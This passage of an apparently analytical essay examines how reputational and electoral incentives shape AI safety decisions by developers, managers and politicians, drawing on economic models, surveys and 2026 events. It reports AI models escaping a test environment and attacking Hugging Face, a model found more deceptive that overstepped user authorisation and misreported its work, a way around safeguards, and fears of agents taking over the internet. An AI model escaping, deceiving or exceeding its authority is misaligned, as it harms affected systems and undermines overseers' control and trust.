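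Participants could also suffer a setback, but only if they won or tied the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Participants chose unsafe development about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and their general attitudes to risk did not reliably predict their choices. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, and that attitudes to risk would help explain their choices.

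The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The odds that a participant would choose unsafe development were roughly 80% higher if the opponent had done so in the previous round. Participants who chose unsafe development in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and not significant when the researchers excluded first-round choices (p = 0.113). It also did not hold for participants who had just made an unsafe choice. The researchers found these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm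 them.

The game also differs from competition between companies. A setback hurt only the participant who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not test whether people neglect harm to others. Every race had two players and the same rewards for speed, so the experiment cannot show whether more competitors or a larger prize would make development less safe. After each round, participants learned what their opponent had chosen, whereas a developer may not find out for months that a rival has cut its safety testing. And no one in the game played the part of investors, who judge which developer deserves more funding when one falls behind.

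## Whether delaying a release makes a developer look weak

When a developer delays a model, investors have to guess why. The developer may have found a dangerous capability, or the model may not be good enough to sell. If investors suspect the model is not good enough, a delay makes even a careful developer look weak, which gives it a reason to release models before they are safe.

### What outsiders infer from a delay

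In a hypothetical example, strong developers are worth $100 billion and weak ones $40 billion. Outsiders think a developer is equally likely to be either, so they value it at $70 billion before any news. They believe strong developers delay 20% of their models and weak ones 60%, because weak developers more often have models that aren't ready.

Of 100 such developers, 10 strong and 30 weak ones delay. Only a quarter of those that delay are strong, so outsiders value a developer that delays at $55 billion. The other 40 strong and 20 weak developers release on time, and outsiders value each of these at $80 billion. A strong developer that delays purely to protect the public therefore loses $25 billion in valuation compared with releasing on time.

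| What outsiders believe | Value after a delay | Value after a release on time | Effect of delaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of being strong; weak developers delay more | $55bn | $80bn | −$25bn |
| 90% chance of being strong; weak developers delay more | $85bn | $97bn | −$12bn |
| Certain to be strong | $100bn | $100bn | $0 |
| 50% chance of being strong; strong developers delay more | $85bn | $60bn | +$25bn |
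| 50% chance of being strong; both delay equally often | $70bn | $70bn | $0 |

The penalty for delaying a release is smaller for a developer with an established reputation, and it disappears if outsiders already know how able the developer is. It is also small for a developer that outsiders think is very likely weak. If they give it only a 10% chance of being strong, a delay costs it about $9 billion.

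The effect reverses if outsiders think that only strong developers build anything dangerous enough to hold back. If they believe that strong developers delay 60% of their models and weak ones 20%, a delay raises a developer's value by $25 billion compared with releasing on time. Uncertainty about ability therefore makes the effect of a delay larger, but whether it is a loss or a gain depends on which developers outsiders expect to delay.

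A developer can try to influence outsiders' beliefs about its ability by explaining the delay, but a weak developer has an incentive to claim that its unfinished model is too dangerous to release. If this led weak developers to delay as often as strong ones, outsiders would learn nothing about ability from a delay.

Both the loss and the gain can distort decisions about safety. A strong developer facing the $25 billion penalty will release a model on time unless delay would save it more than $25 billion plus any lost sales. This is private underinvestment, because the developer would delay more readily if outsiders could see its ability. When delay brings a $25 billion gain, the developer may hold back models that are already safe.

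The penalty can also grow as developers respond to it. If strong developers cut their delays to 10% of their models, weak developers make up a larger share of those that still delay, and the penalty rises to $33 billion. A rule requiring every developer to test its models for another three months would remove the penalty for that delay, since strong and weak developers would all have to wait.

### Managers who avoid being tested

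The managers who decide on a release also have their own careers to consider. The second half of Holmström's paper is about managers' attitudes to risk. Firms often complain that their managers, especially young ones, are too cautious. A large firm could in principle solve this by paying managers a fixed salary, but other employers would then bid away those who looked most able. Managers' future pay therefore still depends on how their projects turn out.

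Suppose a talented manager's projects succeed 80% of the time and an untalented manager's 40%, and nobody knows which kind a manager is. If employers initially see a 50% chance that the manager is talented, a success raises their estimate to 67% and a failure lowers it to 25%. Since 60% of projects succeed, their estimate still averages 50%. A manager who dislikes risk would rather propose nothing and keep the estimate at 50% for certain. Employers can't object, because only the manager knows which projects were available.

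Such a manager also prefers projects whose failure would be easy to excuse. The manager is concerned with how clearly the result will reveal talent, rather than with the possible gains and losses that matter to the firm.

In Holmström's other example, even a manager who doesn't mind risk has a reason to avoid it. A project earns 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. An untalented manager's project succeeds half the time. Each of a talented manager's projects has its own probability of success, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The manager knows this probability but can't prove it to anyone. The firm wants the project to go ahead whenever the probability is above 50%.

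If employers expect managers to follow that rule, they will assume that a typical project has a 75% chance of success. A manager whose project has only a 60% chance is more likely to fail than employers assume, and so expects to lose reputation by going ahead. Only managers whose chance is above 75% will proceed. Once employers realise this, they will raise their assumption to 87.5%, and managers below that will hold back too. This continues until nobody invests.

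### Advisers who recommend the safe option

Lukyanov, Vlasova and Ziskelevich (2025), in *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice*, find a milder version of the same problem. An adviser recommends either a safe option or a risky project, such as a product launch. More able advisers have more accurate private information, but at first nobody, including the adviser, knows how able the adviser is. Outsiders learn nothing about ability from a safe recommendation, so it leaves the adviser's reputation unchanged. Recommending a risky project improves the adviser's reputation if the project succeeds and damages it if the project fails.

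Advisers recommend a risky project only when they are confident enough that it will succeed. An adviser who just meets that threshold is less confident than the typical adviser who recommends a project, and so would lose reputation on average by recommending it. In the paper's numerical example, the organisation would want any project with at least a 50% chance of success, but the adviser recommends only those with at least 52.5%. A success then raises the estimated chance that the adviser has high ability from 50% to 56%, and a failure lowers it to 39%. The gap between the two thresholds is small because the adviser also has a personal stake in the project's outcome.

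Lukyanov and colleagues find that an organisation can encourage bolder advice more cheaply by compensating the adviser when a recommended project fails than by paying a bonus when it succeeds. In their example, compensation costs about 39% less. A success bonus goes mostly to confident advisers who would have recommended the project anyway, whereas compensation for failure goes more often to those who were nearly too cautious to recommend it. The compensation could be a promise that the adviser will keep their job, rather than cash. Even so, the organisation never finds it worthwhile to remove all the excess caution.

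Secrecy can also protect the reputations of advisers who propose projects. Suppose an internal reviewer can veto bad projects. A veto that outsiders see damages the adviser's reputation as much as a failed launch would, but the damage is smaller if outsiders can't tell a veto from a decision to propose nothing. An AI developer that conceals which models it rejected internally may therefore get franker proposals from its staff, although outsiders learn less about how it handles risk.

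Career concerns can also encourage risk-taking. Holmström notes that managers may welcome risk when pay rises steeply with perceived talent. AI executives whose shares would rise sharply after a successful model may be in this position. Managers who know they are undervalued may also take risks to prove their ability. Lukyanov and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Chen in which managers who privately know their own ability can take on too many risky projects instead of too few.

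In *Endogenous Vindication* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025), a project can go ahead only if an expert certifies it, much as a safety team might have to approve a release. Experts withhold certificates to protect their reputations only if they dislike risk to their income. Every favourable assessment in the model carries the same confidence, so no expert is less sure than employers assume. When clients work harder to make a project succeed, a failure is harder to blame on poor execution, which can make the expert more reluctant to certify the project.

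### When release is the default

In these models, managers tend towards caution because doing nothing leaves their reputations unchanged. This assumption fits a new kind of product that nobody outside the company is expecting. If managers hold it back, outsiders may never know it existed, but if they release it and it fails, everyone can see who was responsible.

Release becomes the default when outsiders expect new models on a regular schedule. In late August 2026, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 remarked in *OpenAI 的中场战事* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had released a new frontier model for almost two months. When a gap this short attracts comment, managers can't delay a major model without outsiders drawing conclusions about its quality.

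A manager who releases such a model on schedule does what everyone expects and, because severe accidents are rare, will probably keep their reputation. If they delay it, they have to explain why and can rarely prove that the delay prevented anything. The delay looks unnecessary if a rival releases a similar model without trouble. Career concerns therefore favour release, although the same manager might be cautious about an unexpected product.

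The remedy that Lukyanov and colleagues propose would also have to change. To get honest warnings, a developer would need to protect staff who recommended a delay that later seemed unnecessary, instead of staff who recommended a launch that failed. Promising protection only after a failed launch would make early release more attractive.

### OpenAI's delays of Astra

OpenAI held back two models in 2026 for different reasons. In August it said it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model, Astra, had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. An investor could take the delay as a sign of strength, because a weak model would not raise such a concern.

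Another, less flattering reason for the delay was that OpenAI models had escaped a test environment in July and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later and then paused training of new models for two weeks to improve its safeguards. Astra had no part in the attack, but OpenAI said the pause had helped delay its release. OpenAI released Astra in early September.

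Commentators disagreed about what OpenAI's caution showed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated OpenAI's further pause in August as a contest of nerve with Anthropic while both companies were preparing to go public. Anthropic had just said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Outsiders who believed this could take OpenAI's pause as a sign that its safeguards had fallen behind Anthropic's.

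Others interviewed or quoted by Axios saw the pause more favourably. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and he thought that more researchers would have done so without a pause. A delay may therefore help a developer keep its employees even if it worries investors.

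爱范儿 suggested that Anthropic was in a position to wait because it had the most advanced models, whereas OpenAI was behind on both models and revenue. Similarly, in the example, a developer that outsiders think is 90% likely to be strong loses $12 billion by delaying, while one they think is 50% likely to be strong loses $25 billion. But a company that is behind may also lose more customers to its rivals while it waits, whatever investors think of its ability.

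In late September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "laziness". But it had fallen short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them what work it had done. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that internal tests had also found it more deceptive than its predecessor.

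Unlike the critical cyber capabilities that delayed the original Astra, these faults would make a model less useful to ordinary customers, so outsiders could conclude that OpenAI had failed to build a good product. But the timing suggests that the company was willing to make a sacrifice. It gave up the launch just before its annual developer conference, and on the day that Anthropic released a competing model, Sonnet 5.5.

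According to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the *Wall Street Journal* called the decision one of the clearest signs yet that misbehaving AI agents could slow the whole industry. Investors who took this view would have little reason to think less of OpenAI relative to its rivals, because they would expect other developers to face the same problem.

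The coverage includes only one measure of investor opinion, and it is weak. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that users of Stocktwits, a message board for small investors, were "bearish" about OpenAI and were posting few messages about it. It did not compare this with sentiment before the announcement, and OpenAI was also facing a lawsuit and a new rival product. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how the cancellation affected OpenAI's sales or valuation.

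### Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic instead showed outsiders what Claude Mythos Preview could do without selling it to everyone. In the system card, which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic reported a "striking leap" in benchmark scores over its previous best model. It said it was not making Mythos generally available because of the large increase in capabilities.

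Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing security flaws in important software. According to Anthropic's announcement, Mythos had already found thousands of flaws that the software's makers did not know about. Participants would pay $25 per million tokens (small pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced, so the restricted release could still bring in some revenue.

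Anthropic gave outsiders evidence of its ability without a general release. The more convincing they found the scores and the security flaws, the less they had to judge Anthropic by its decision to hold the model back. OpenAI could not get the same benefit from cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because the faults it disclosed were evidence against the model.

Some people accepted Anthropic's explanation, including the software developer Willison, who in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* considered the security risks credible and thought giving trusted teams more time was a reasonable trade-off. Others suspected another motive, and TechCrunch's *Is Anthropic limiting the release of Mythos to protect the internet* asked whether the security concerns were a cover for a bigger problem at the company.

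One theory was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve such a large model to everyone. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic hid Mythos 5 limits on ML research* lists this among the explanations circulating but offers no proof. An investor who believed it would see the restriction as a sign of limited resources, while one who accepted the official explanation would see it as a sign of an unusually capable model.

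Cynics also described the warnings about Mythos as marketing. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* expresses some sympathy for this view, but says the cautious release may have been justified. It argues that Anthropic sincerely believes its safety arguments, and that these arguments also help its business, partly by attracting researchers. If so, a developer can benefit commercially from caution even when its safety concerns are genuine.

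Investors were not put off. On 15 April, about a week after the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reported offers that valued Anthropic at more than double the $350 billion it was valued at before raising money in February. By the end of the month, Anthropic was considering offers at a valuation above $900 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026).

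These offers do not show that holding Mythos back raised Anthropic's value. The Next Web's *Anthropic attracts $800 billion valuation offers as revenue hits $30 billion* (2026) reported that the company's annualised revenue had grown from $1 billion at the end of 2024 to $30 billion by early April 2026. That growth alone could have attracted much higher offers. Investors also learned at the same time how capable Mythos was and that Anthropic would restrict it. They might have offered even more if Anthropic had released the model to everyone.

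No published estimate appears to separate the effect of the restriction from that of revenue growth or the news about the model's abilities. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares when it announced these decisions, so there was no share price to compare before and after. Even a share price would have combined investors' reactions to the restriction and to Mythos's abilities.

Anthropic held back general access for only about two months. In June it released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Safeguards sent certain requests about biology and cybersecurity to a less capable model. Anthropic said it was being deliberately conservative, although this meant also diverting some legitimate scientific and security work.

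Stratechery reports that soon after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around the safeguards. It considered the flaw minor, but to comply with the order it had to switch off both models for all its customers. A developer deciding whether to delay therefore also has to consider the sales and reputation it could lose if a release goes wrong.

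## Whether voters reward leaders for safety work they cannot see

Politicians, like AI developers, depend on people who see only part of what they do to prevent harm from AI. Voters can see that a president has signed an AI safety law, but they rarely see how well officials carry it out, and they cannot see the disasters it prevents. Leaders who want to be re-elected may therefore put too little work into safety, or adopt safety policies that merely look good.

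### Leaders who do what looks right

Political scientists call it pandering when leaders make a popular decision they know is wrong. Liu (2026) notes in *Motivating Careerists* that leaders in earlier models pander to look either loyal or smart.

Suppose a president must decide whether to require outside tests of AI models before release. The president knows whether the rule would do more good than harm, while voters think there is a 70% chance that it would. Half of all presidents share voters' aims, and the other half oppose any such rule, perhaps to please donors. If all presidents followed their own aims, those who share voters' aims would reject the rule 30% of the time and the rest would always reject it. Voters would then think that a president who rejected it had only a 23% chance of sharing their aims. This gives a president who shares voters' aims a reason to approve the rule even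 when they know it would do more harm than good.

The same thing can happen when voters are unsure of a president's ability. Suppose all presidents want to make the right decision, but only half can always tell whether the rule is worthwhile, and the other half are right 60% of the time. If every president follows their own judgement, approving the rule raises voters' estimate of the chance that a president is able from 50% to 56%, and rejecting it lowers the estimate to 39%.

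In both examples, presidents feel pressure to do whatever voters already favour, because voters judge the decision before they know how it turned out. The result may be useless AI rules if voters favour caution, or too few rules if they favour speed.

### A model of hidden effort in government

In most pandering models, an official only makes a decision. Liu's model also includes the effort of carrying it out. The official first chooses between the status quo and a reform and, if they choose reform, decides how much effort to put into it, from 0 to 1. The official knows whether the reform is good or bad, but voters do not. A bad reform always fails, and a good one succeeds with a probability equal to the official's effort.

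A successful reform is worth v to voters, a failed one is worth −v, and the status quo is worth 0. Congruent officials have the same preferences as voters. Reluctant officials prefer the status quo and lose v from any reform, even a successful one. Effort of e lowers either kind of official's utility by e²/λ, so the same effort lowers it less when λ is higher. Keeping the job is worth R to both kinds. Voters want to keep congruent officials, but they cannot tell who is congruent, and a replacement is as likely to be congruent as anyone else in the pool.

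In the following example, v is 1, λ is 0.25 and R is 4. An official's cost of effort is then 1 when effort is 0.5, and 4 when effort is 1.

If voters see only the decision, every official chooses reform, even those who know that it will fail, and voters keep them all. Results make no difference to anyone's job, so the only officials who make any effort are congruent ones with a good reform. A unit of effort turns a loss of v into a gain of v, so it is worth 2v to them. They stop when a little more effort would cost as much as it gains:

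2e/λ = 2v, so e = λv = 0.25

If voters also see whether the reform succeeds, they keep officials whose reforms succeed and dismiss all others. Each unit of effort now brings an official a further R in job security. Effort on a good reform becomes

λ(v + R/2) = 0.75 for a congruent official

λR/2 = 0.50 for a reluctant one

Officials with a bad reform keep the status quo, since they would lose their jobs either way and the reform would do harm. Voters have good reason to judge by results, because congruent officials succeed more often. If half of all officials are congruent, the estimated chance that an official is congruent is 60% after a success and 33% after a failure.

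If voters see effort as well, congruent officials with good reforms can set themselves apart by working hard, much as able workers do by getting education in Spence's model. Any other official who copied them would keep a job worth 4, but lose 1 from the reform and 4e² from the effort. Copying stops being worthwhile when effort reaches √(λ(R − v)), about 0.87. In one equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by changing only their own actions), congruent officials with good reforms work this hard and keep their jobs whether or not they succeed, while all others choose the status quo and lose theirs.

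The same information also allows equilibria in which every official chooses reform and makes the same level of effort, anywhere from 0.25 to 0.87. Officials who did less would look reluctant and lose their jobs. Even officials with bad reforms make this effort, although it cannot help.

The table assumes that half of all officials are congruent and half of all reforms are good. The last column counts only the results of reforms, not any later benefit to voters from keeping a congruent official.

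| What voters see | Who reforms | Effort on a good reform | Who keeps the job | Average result for voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | Everyone | 0.25 if congruent, 0 if reluctant | Everyone | −0.88 |
| Decision and outcome | Everyone with a good reform | 0.75 if congruent, 0.50 if reluctant | Those who succeed | 0.13 |
| Effort too, if officials separate | Congruent officials with a good reform | 0.87 | Those who reform | 0.18 |
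| Effort too, if all reform | Everyone | The same for all, from 0.25 to 0.87 | Everyone | −0.75 to −0.13 |

When voters see only the decision, their payoff is below the 0 they would get if nobody attempted any reform. Liu proves that this arrangement is always the worst of the three for voters. Seeing effort can be better or worse for them than seeing only outcomes. It can be worse because voters who have watched an official work hard have no reason to dismiss that official for bad luck, so they cannot credibly promise to judge by results.

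Liu's example of reform for show is what Chinese critics call "face innovation". Local officials launch reforms to look progressive, do little to make them work, and usually move to another post within three years, before the results are clear. A government could do the same with AI safety by setting up an agency to test models but giving it too few engineers.

### Why voters punish some correct decisions

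When voters judge by outcomes, even a congruent official who correctly rejects a bad reform loses the job. If voters spared everyone who kept the status quo, officials could keep a job worth 4 by doing nothing. Attempting a good reform is worth only 1.25 on average to a congruent official and nothing to a reluctant one, after counting the effort and the risk of dismissal, so nobody would attempt any reform. Liu describes punishing some officials who decided correctly as a political drawback that voters must accept.

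This arrangement is fragile. Both kinds of official reject bad reforms, so voters learn nothing about which kind they have when an official keeps the status quo. The official they dismiss is exactly as likely to be congruent as the replacement. If voters preferred an experienced incumbent even slightly, they would keep the official, and the incentive to reform would disappear. Liu also sets aside another equilibrium, in which every official keeps the status quo and stays in office.

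In the example, reluctant officials are only just willing to attempt a good reform, and they would refuse if the job were worth less than 4 to them. The efforts of 0.75 and 0.50 therefore require officials who care a great deal about staying in office.

Voters in Liu's model are trying to judge what officials want, not how able they are. A given amount of effort is equally burdensome for every official and does the same good. The model therefore cannot show whether uncertainty about a leader's ability reduces safety effort, as signal jamming does for developers. It does show that uncertainty about motives can increase effort. If voters already knew which officials were congruent, the outcome of a reform would not change their minds, so no official could earn the job through success. A congruent official would lose 0.75 on average by attempting even a good reform, and would keep the status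 quo.

The same applies to officials who don't face re-election. Maskin and Tirole argued in 2004 that such officials, judges for example, can make better decisions because they don't need to pander. Liu replies that they also have less reason to do the work that follows a decision, and in Liu's model they never choose reform.

### Do voters reward disaster prevention?

The best-known evidence about how voters treat prevention comes from natural disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) analyzed American data on disasters, government spending and election returns, and found that voters reward the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness. They also estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. On these figures, a president who moved money from relief to preparedness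 would prevent future damage but lose votes.

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters are short-sighted, but their data cover only how people voted. Voters might not care about preparedness, or they might care but not know which governments had paid for it.

For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023, after concern about Covid had faded. In the 2021 survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Prevention had majority support even among Republicans and people who distrusted government.

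The researchers then described a governor seeking re-election and told each person whether the governor had increased spending on prevention or relief. They said that any increase meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Increasing prevention spending improved the governor's support 3.3 times as much as increasing relief spending did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and 1.5 points for relief.

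These respondents were judging an imaginary governor, and they were not a random sample of Americans. To check whether voters act on such views, Gilens and colleagues looked at 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put on the ballot between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82% of them, compared with 75% of all referendums that legislatures put on the ballot over a similar period. With only 11 cases, the difference is less than one referendum, so prevention appears to be about as popular as other proposals.

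The two studies are consistent if voters reward prevention when they know about it but usually don't know about it. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent. In real elections, relief follows a disaster that is already in the news, while few people hear about a strengthened dam. Gilens and colleagues cite research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022), who found that state legislators wrongly believed their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Legislators who believe this have little reason to publicise their prevention work, so voters remain unaware of it.

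Telling voters about spending may not be enough if they suspect the motives behind it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) models politicians who privately know their own motives. Rational voters in the model re-elect incumbents at very high rates, even though they are certain that those incumbents spend too little on prevention. They would even punish an incumbent who spent more.

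Suppose, for example, that half of politicians are corrupt and like large prevention budgets because they can divert money to friends, while voters can't easily check what the money achieved. If corrupt politicians propose a large budget 60% of the time and honest ones 30% of the time, seeing a large budget lowers voters' estimate of the chance that a politician is honest from 50% to 33%. An honest politician may therefore propose a small budget, even though voters would be better off with more prevention.

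The survey offers some evidence against this explanation, since people did not find the risk of corruption a particularly good reason to favour relief. But they were judging prevention in general, and might be more suspicious of a particular politician who asked them to pay for it.

All of this evidence concerns familiar dangers. Americans have seen floods and epidemics and know roughly what a flood barrier does, but they have not seen an AI catastrophe and may find it harder to judge whether a proposed safeguard would help. The studies suggest that voters can value prevention, but they do not show that voters would recognise good AI policy.

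### Protection that voters can see

*Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2007) models a government that can fight terrorism with visible measures against particular tactics or with general work that voters don't see. In the model, a government whose interests differ from those of voters spends too much on the visible measures.

Suppose terrorists can attack planes, trains or stadiums, and an attack on any of them has a 10% chance of success. For the same money, a government can screen air passengers, which cuts the chance to 2% for planes, or hire investigators, who cut it to 6% for every target. If the government chooses screening, terrorists switch to trains and still succeed 10% of the time. Investigators would protect people better, but voters don't see their work. Voters do see airport queues, so a government that wants to prove it takes terrorism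 seriously will choose screening.

A government could make the same mistake with AI by banning one notorious misuse while neglecting the staff who look for unfamiliar dangers. People who want to do harm could then turn to a different model or method. Developers are similarly tempted to do the safety work that outsiders see and neglect the rest.

How much a leader gains from visible action also depends on what voters already believe. *The Partisan Politics of Counterterrorism* presents a model in which left-wing governments respond to terrorism more aggressively than right-wing ones because they need to convince voters they can be trusted. In the model, a terrorist attack damages a left-wing government's reputation and improves a right-wing government's. If voters react to AI similarly, leaders they suspect of being too close to AI companies will have the strongest reason to take tough, visible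 measures, and an AI disaster will damage some leaders more than others.

### The call to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable, and American politicians had to respond. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

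Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and said Anthropic would do so whatever others did. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on speed, which would need government support. He wanted democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He did not ask companies to stop training models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed with his concerns. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

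President Trump rejected it the next day. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were warning of things that would not happen, and that he wanted America to keep its lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Business Day's *Trump dismisses ‘very negative forces’ warning over AI risks* (2026). He also said the government could put guardrails in place. A day later, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reported. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium, saying China would overtake the United States. He wanted companies to take the lead in making AI safer.

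Trump and his advisers also questioned the executives' motives. Trump called the warnings a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to Trump, suspected regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to hold back newer rivals. He added that AI companies had another selfish reason to slow down, because they could face enormous legal claims if their models enabled a serious cyberattack. He told them to slow down on their own if their unreleased models were so frightening.

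The suspicion is hard to dispel because an executive who fears a catastrophe and one who wants to hamper rivals could make the same speech. A politician who supports the request comes under some of the same suspicion, like the honest politician who proposes a large prevention budget. A company that acts unilaterally gives better evidence of sincerity, because it burdens itself without restraining its rivals, but only if outsiders can tell that it has acted.

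In November, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) for independent safety tests, with government power to block dangerous models. He also suggested that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). He said Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original date or would see when training began. If politicians leave the pace of development to companies, as Sacks and Johnson suggested, voters have the same difficulty telling whether those companies have slowed down.

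Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wanted to go further than Amodei and proposed a permanent ban on AI too powerful for people to control. Voters would notice such a ban more easily than a well-run testing programme, but its effect would still depend on how well the government enforced it.

### What voters say they want

Trump's position was unpopular. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI.

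However, few people thought either party was better at dealing with AI, so a president who chose caution might satisfy most voters without winning many from the other side. The disapproval also does not show that Trump lost support by rejecting a slowdown. Some who disapproved would have disliked his handling of any issue, and others may have been thinking of jobs or data centres.

Voters also want things that may conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey of 2,051 adults a few days after Amodei's first essay. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. A leader can cite public opinion for either goal. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports on a December 2025 poll in which voters had to choose between the two. About eight in ten preferred careful development to moving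 rapidly to stay ahead of countries such as China. They disagreed about who should be in charge, with 28% choosing the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

As early as August 2023, Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported a poll in which 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three years later, Congress had still passed no law to slow AI development. Popular support was evidently not enough to produce one, perhaps because few people chose candidates based on the issue or because politicians doubted that they would.

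Demand Progress, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, commissioned a survey of 2,257 likely voters in late 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025), 61% of Democrats and 68% of independents said they would be less likely to support a Democrat in Congress who voted to stop states from regulating AI. About 15% of each group said they would be more likely to. People tend to give an issue more weight when a survey asks about it alone than they would in an election, so the real effect on votes is probably smaller. The question was also about a public decision to support or oppose a bill, so the results don't show whether voters would reward a politician for enforcing AI rules well.

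Voters can act more easily on their opposition to data centres than on their worries about AI's risks. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October 2026 poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which about two-thirds of Americans opposed building new data centres. In the same poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A politician who blocks a data centre can show voters that it was not built, but one who hires experts to look for ways models could help hackers has nothing comparable to show, even though more people worry about hacking than about most other risks of AI.

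### When success looks like nothing happening

In Liu's model, the effort levels of 0.75 and 0.50 depend on voters learning whether a reform succeeded. An AI safety rule succeeds when no disaster happens, but in most years none would have happened without the rule either, so voters can see that the government adopted the rule but not what it prevented.

Changing the example shows how much this matters. Suppose a presidential term without an effective safety rule carries a 4% chance of an AI disaster, and a president who adopts a rule can remove a share of that risk equal to the effort they put into enforcing it. Voters dismiss the president only if a disaster happens. The rule's benefits stay the same, because a disaster is rarer than a failed reform but far more damaging.

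A unit of effort now raises the president's chance of keeping the job by 4 percentage points instead of 100. A congruent president's effort falls from 0.75 to 0.27, and a reluctant one's from 0.50 to 0.02. These levels are close to the 0.25 and 0 they choose when voters see only the decision. If voters initially think that half of presidents are congruent, a term without a disaster raises their estimate of the chance that this president is congruent from 50% to only 50.3%.

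AI also differs from Liu's model in that leaving the rules alone may be dangerous. In the model, the status quo is safe, and the danger comes from reforms that fail. A president who does nothing about AI will probably get through a term without a disaster and look no worse than one who enforced a good rule. If a disaster happens, voters may ask why the government was unprepared, but Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that they may also reward a president who responds generously.

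Near misses could give voters some evidence before a disaster. The attack on Hugging Face was one, and it led Amodei to call for a slowdown. He acknowledged that it was easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Trump could reply that the robots were not going to take over the world, and voters had seen no disaster that would help them judge which man was right.

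## Whether managers of listed companies cut spending that investors cannot see

Stein's model, like Bebchuk and Stole's, predicts that managers who worry about their company's share price will cut useful spending that investors cannot see. No published study appears to have tested this on safety work at an AI developer. The closest tests come from older industries, which have long records of injuries, accidents and research budgets.

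Companies can also neglect safety for reasons other than impressing investors. A company short of cash may cut safety spending along with everything else, and a company with more orders than it can fill may be unwilling to stop work for repairs. The most informative studies are those in which these explanations predict different results from a desire to impress investors.

### Companies that just meet profit forecasts

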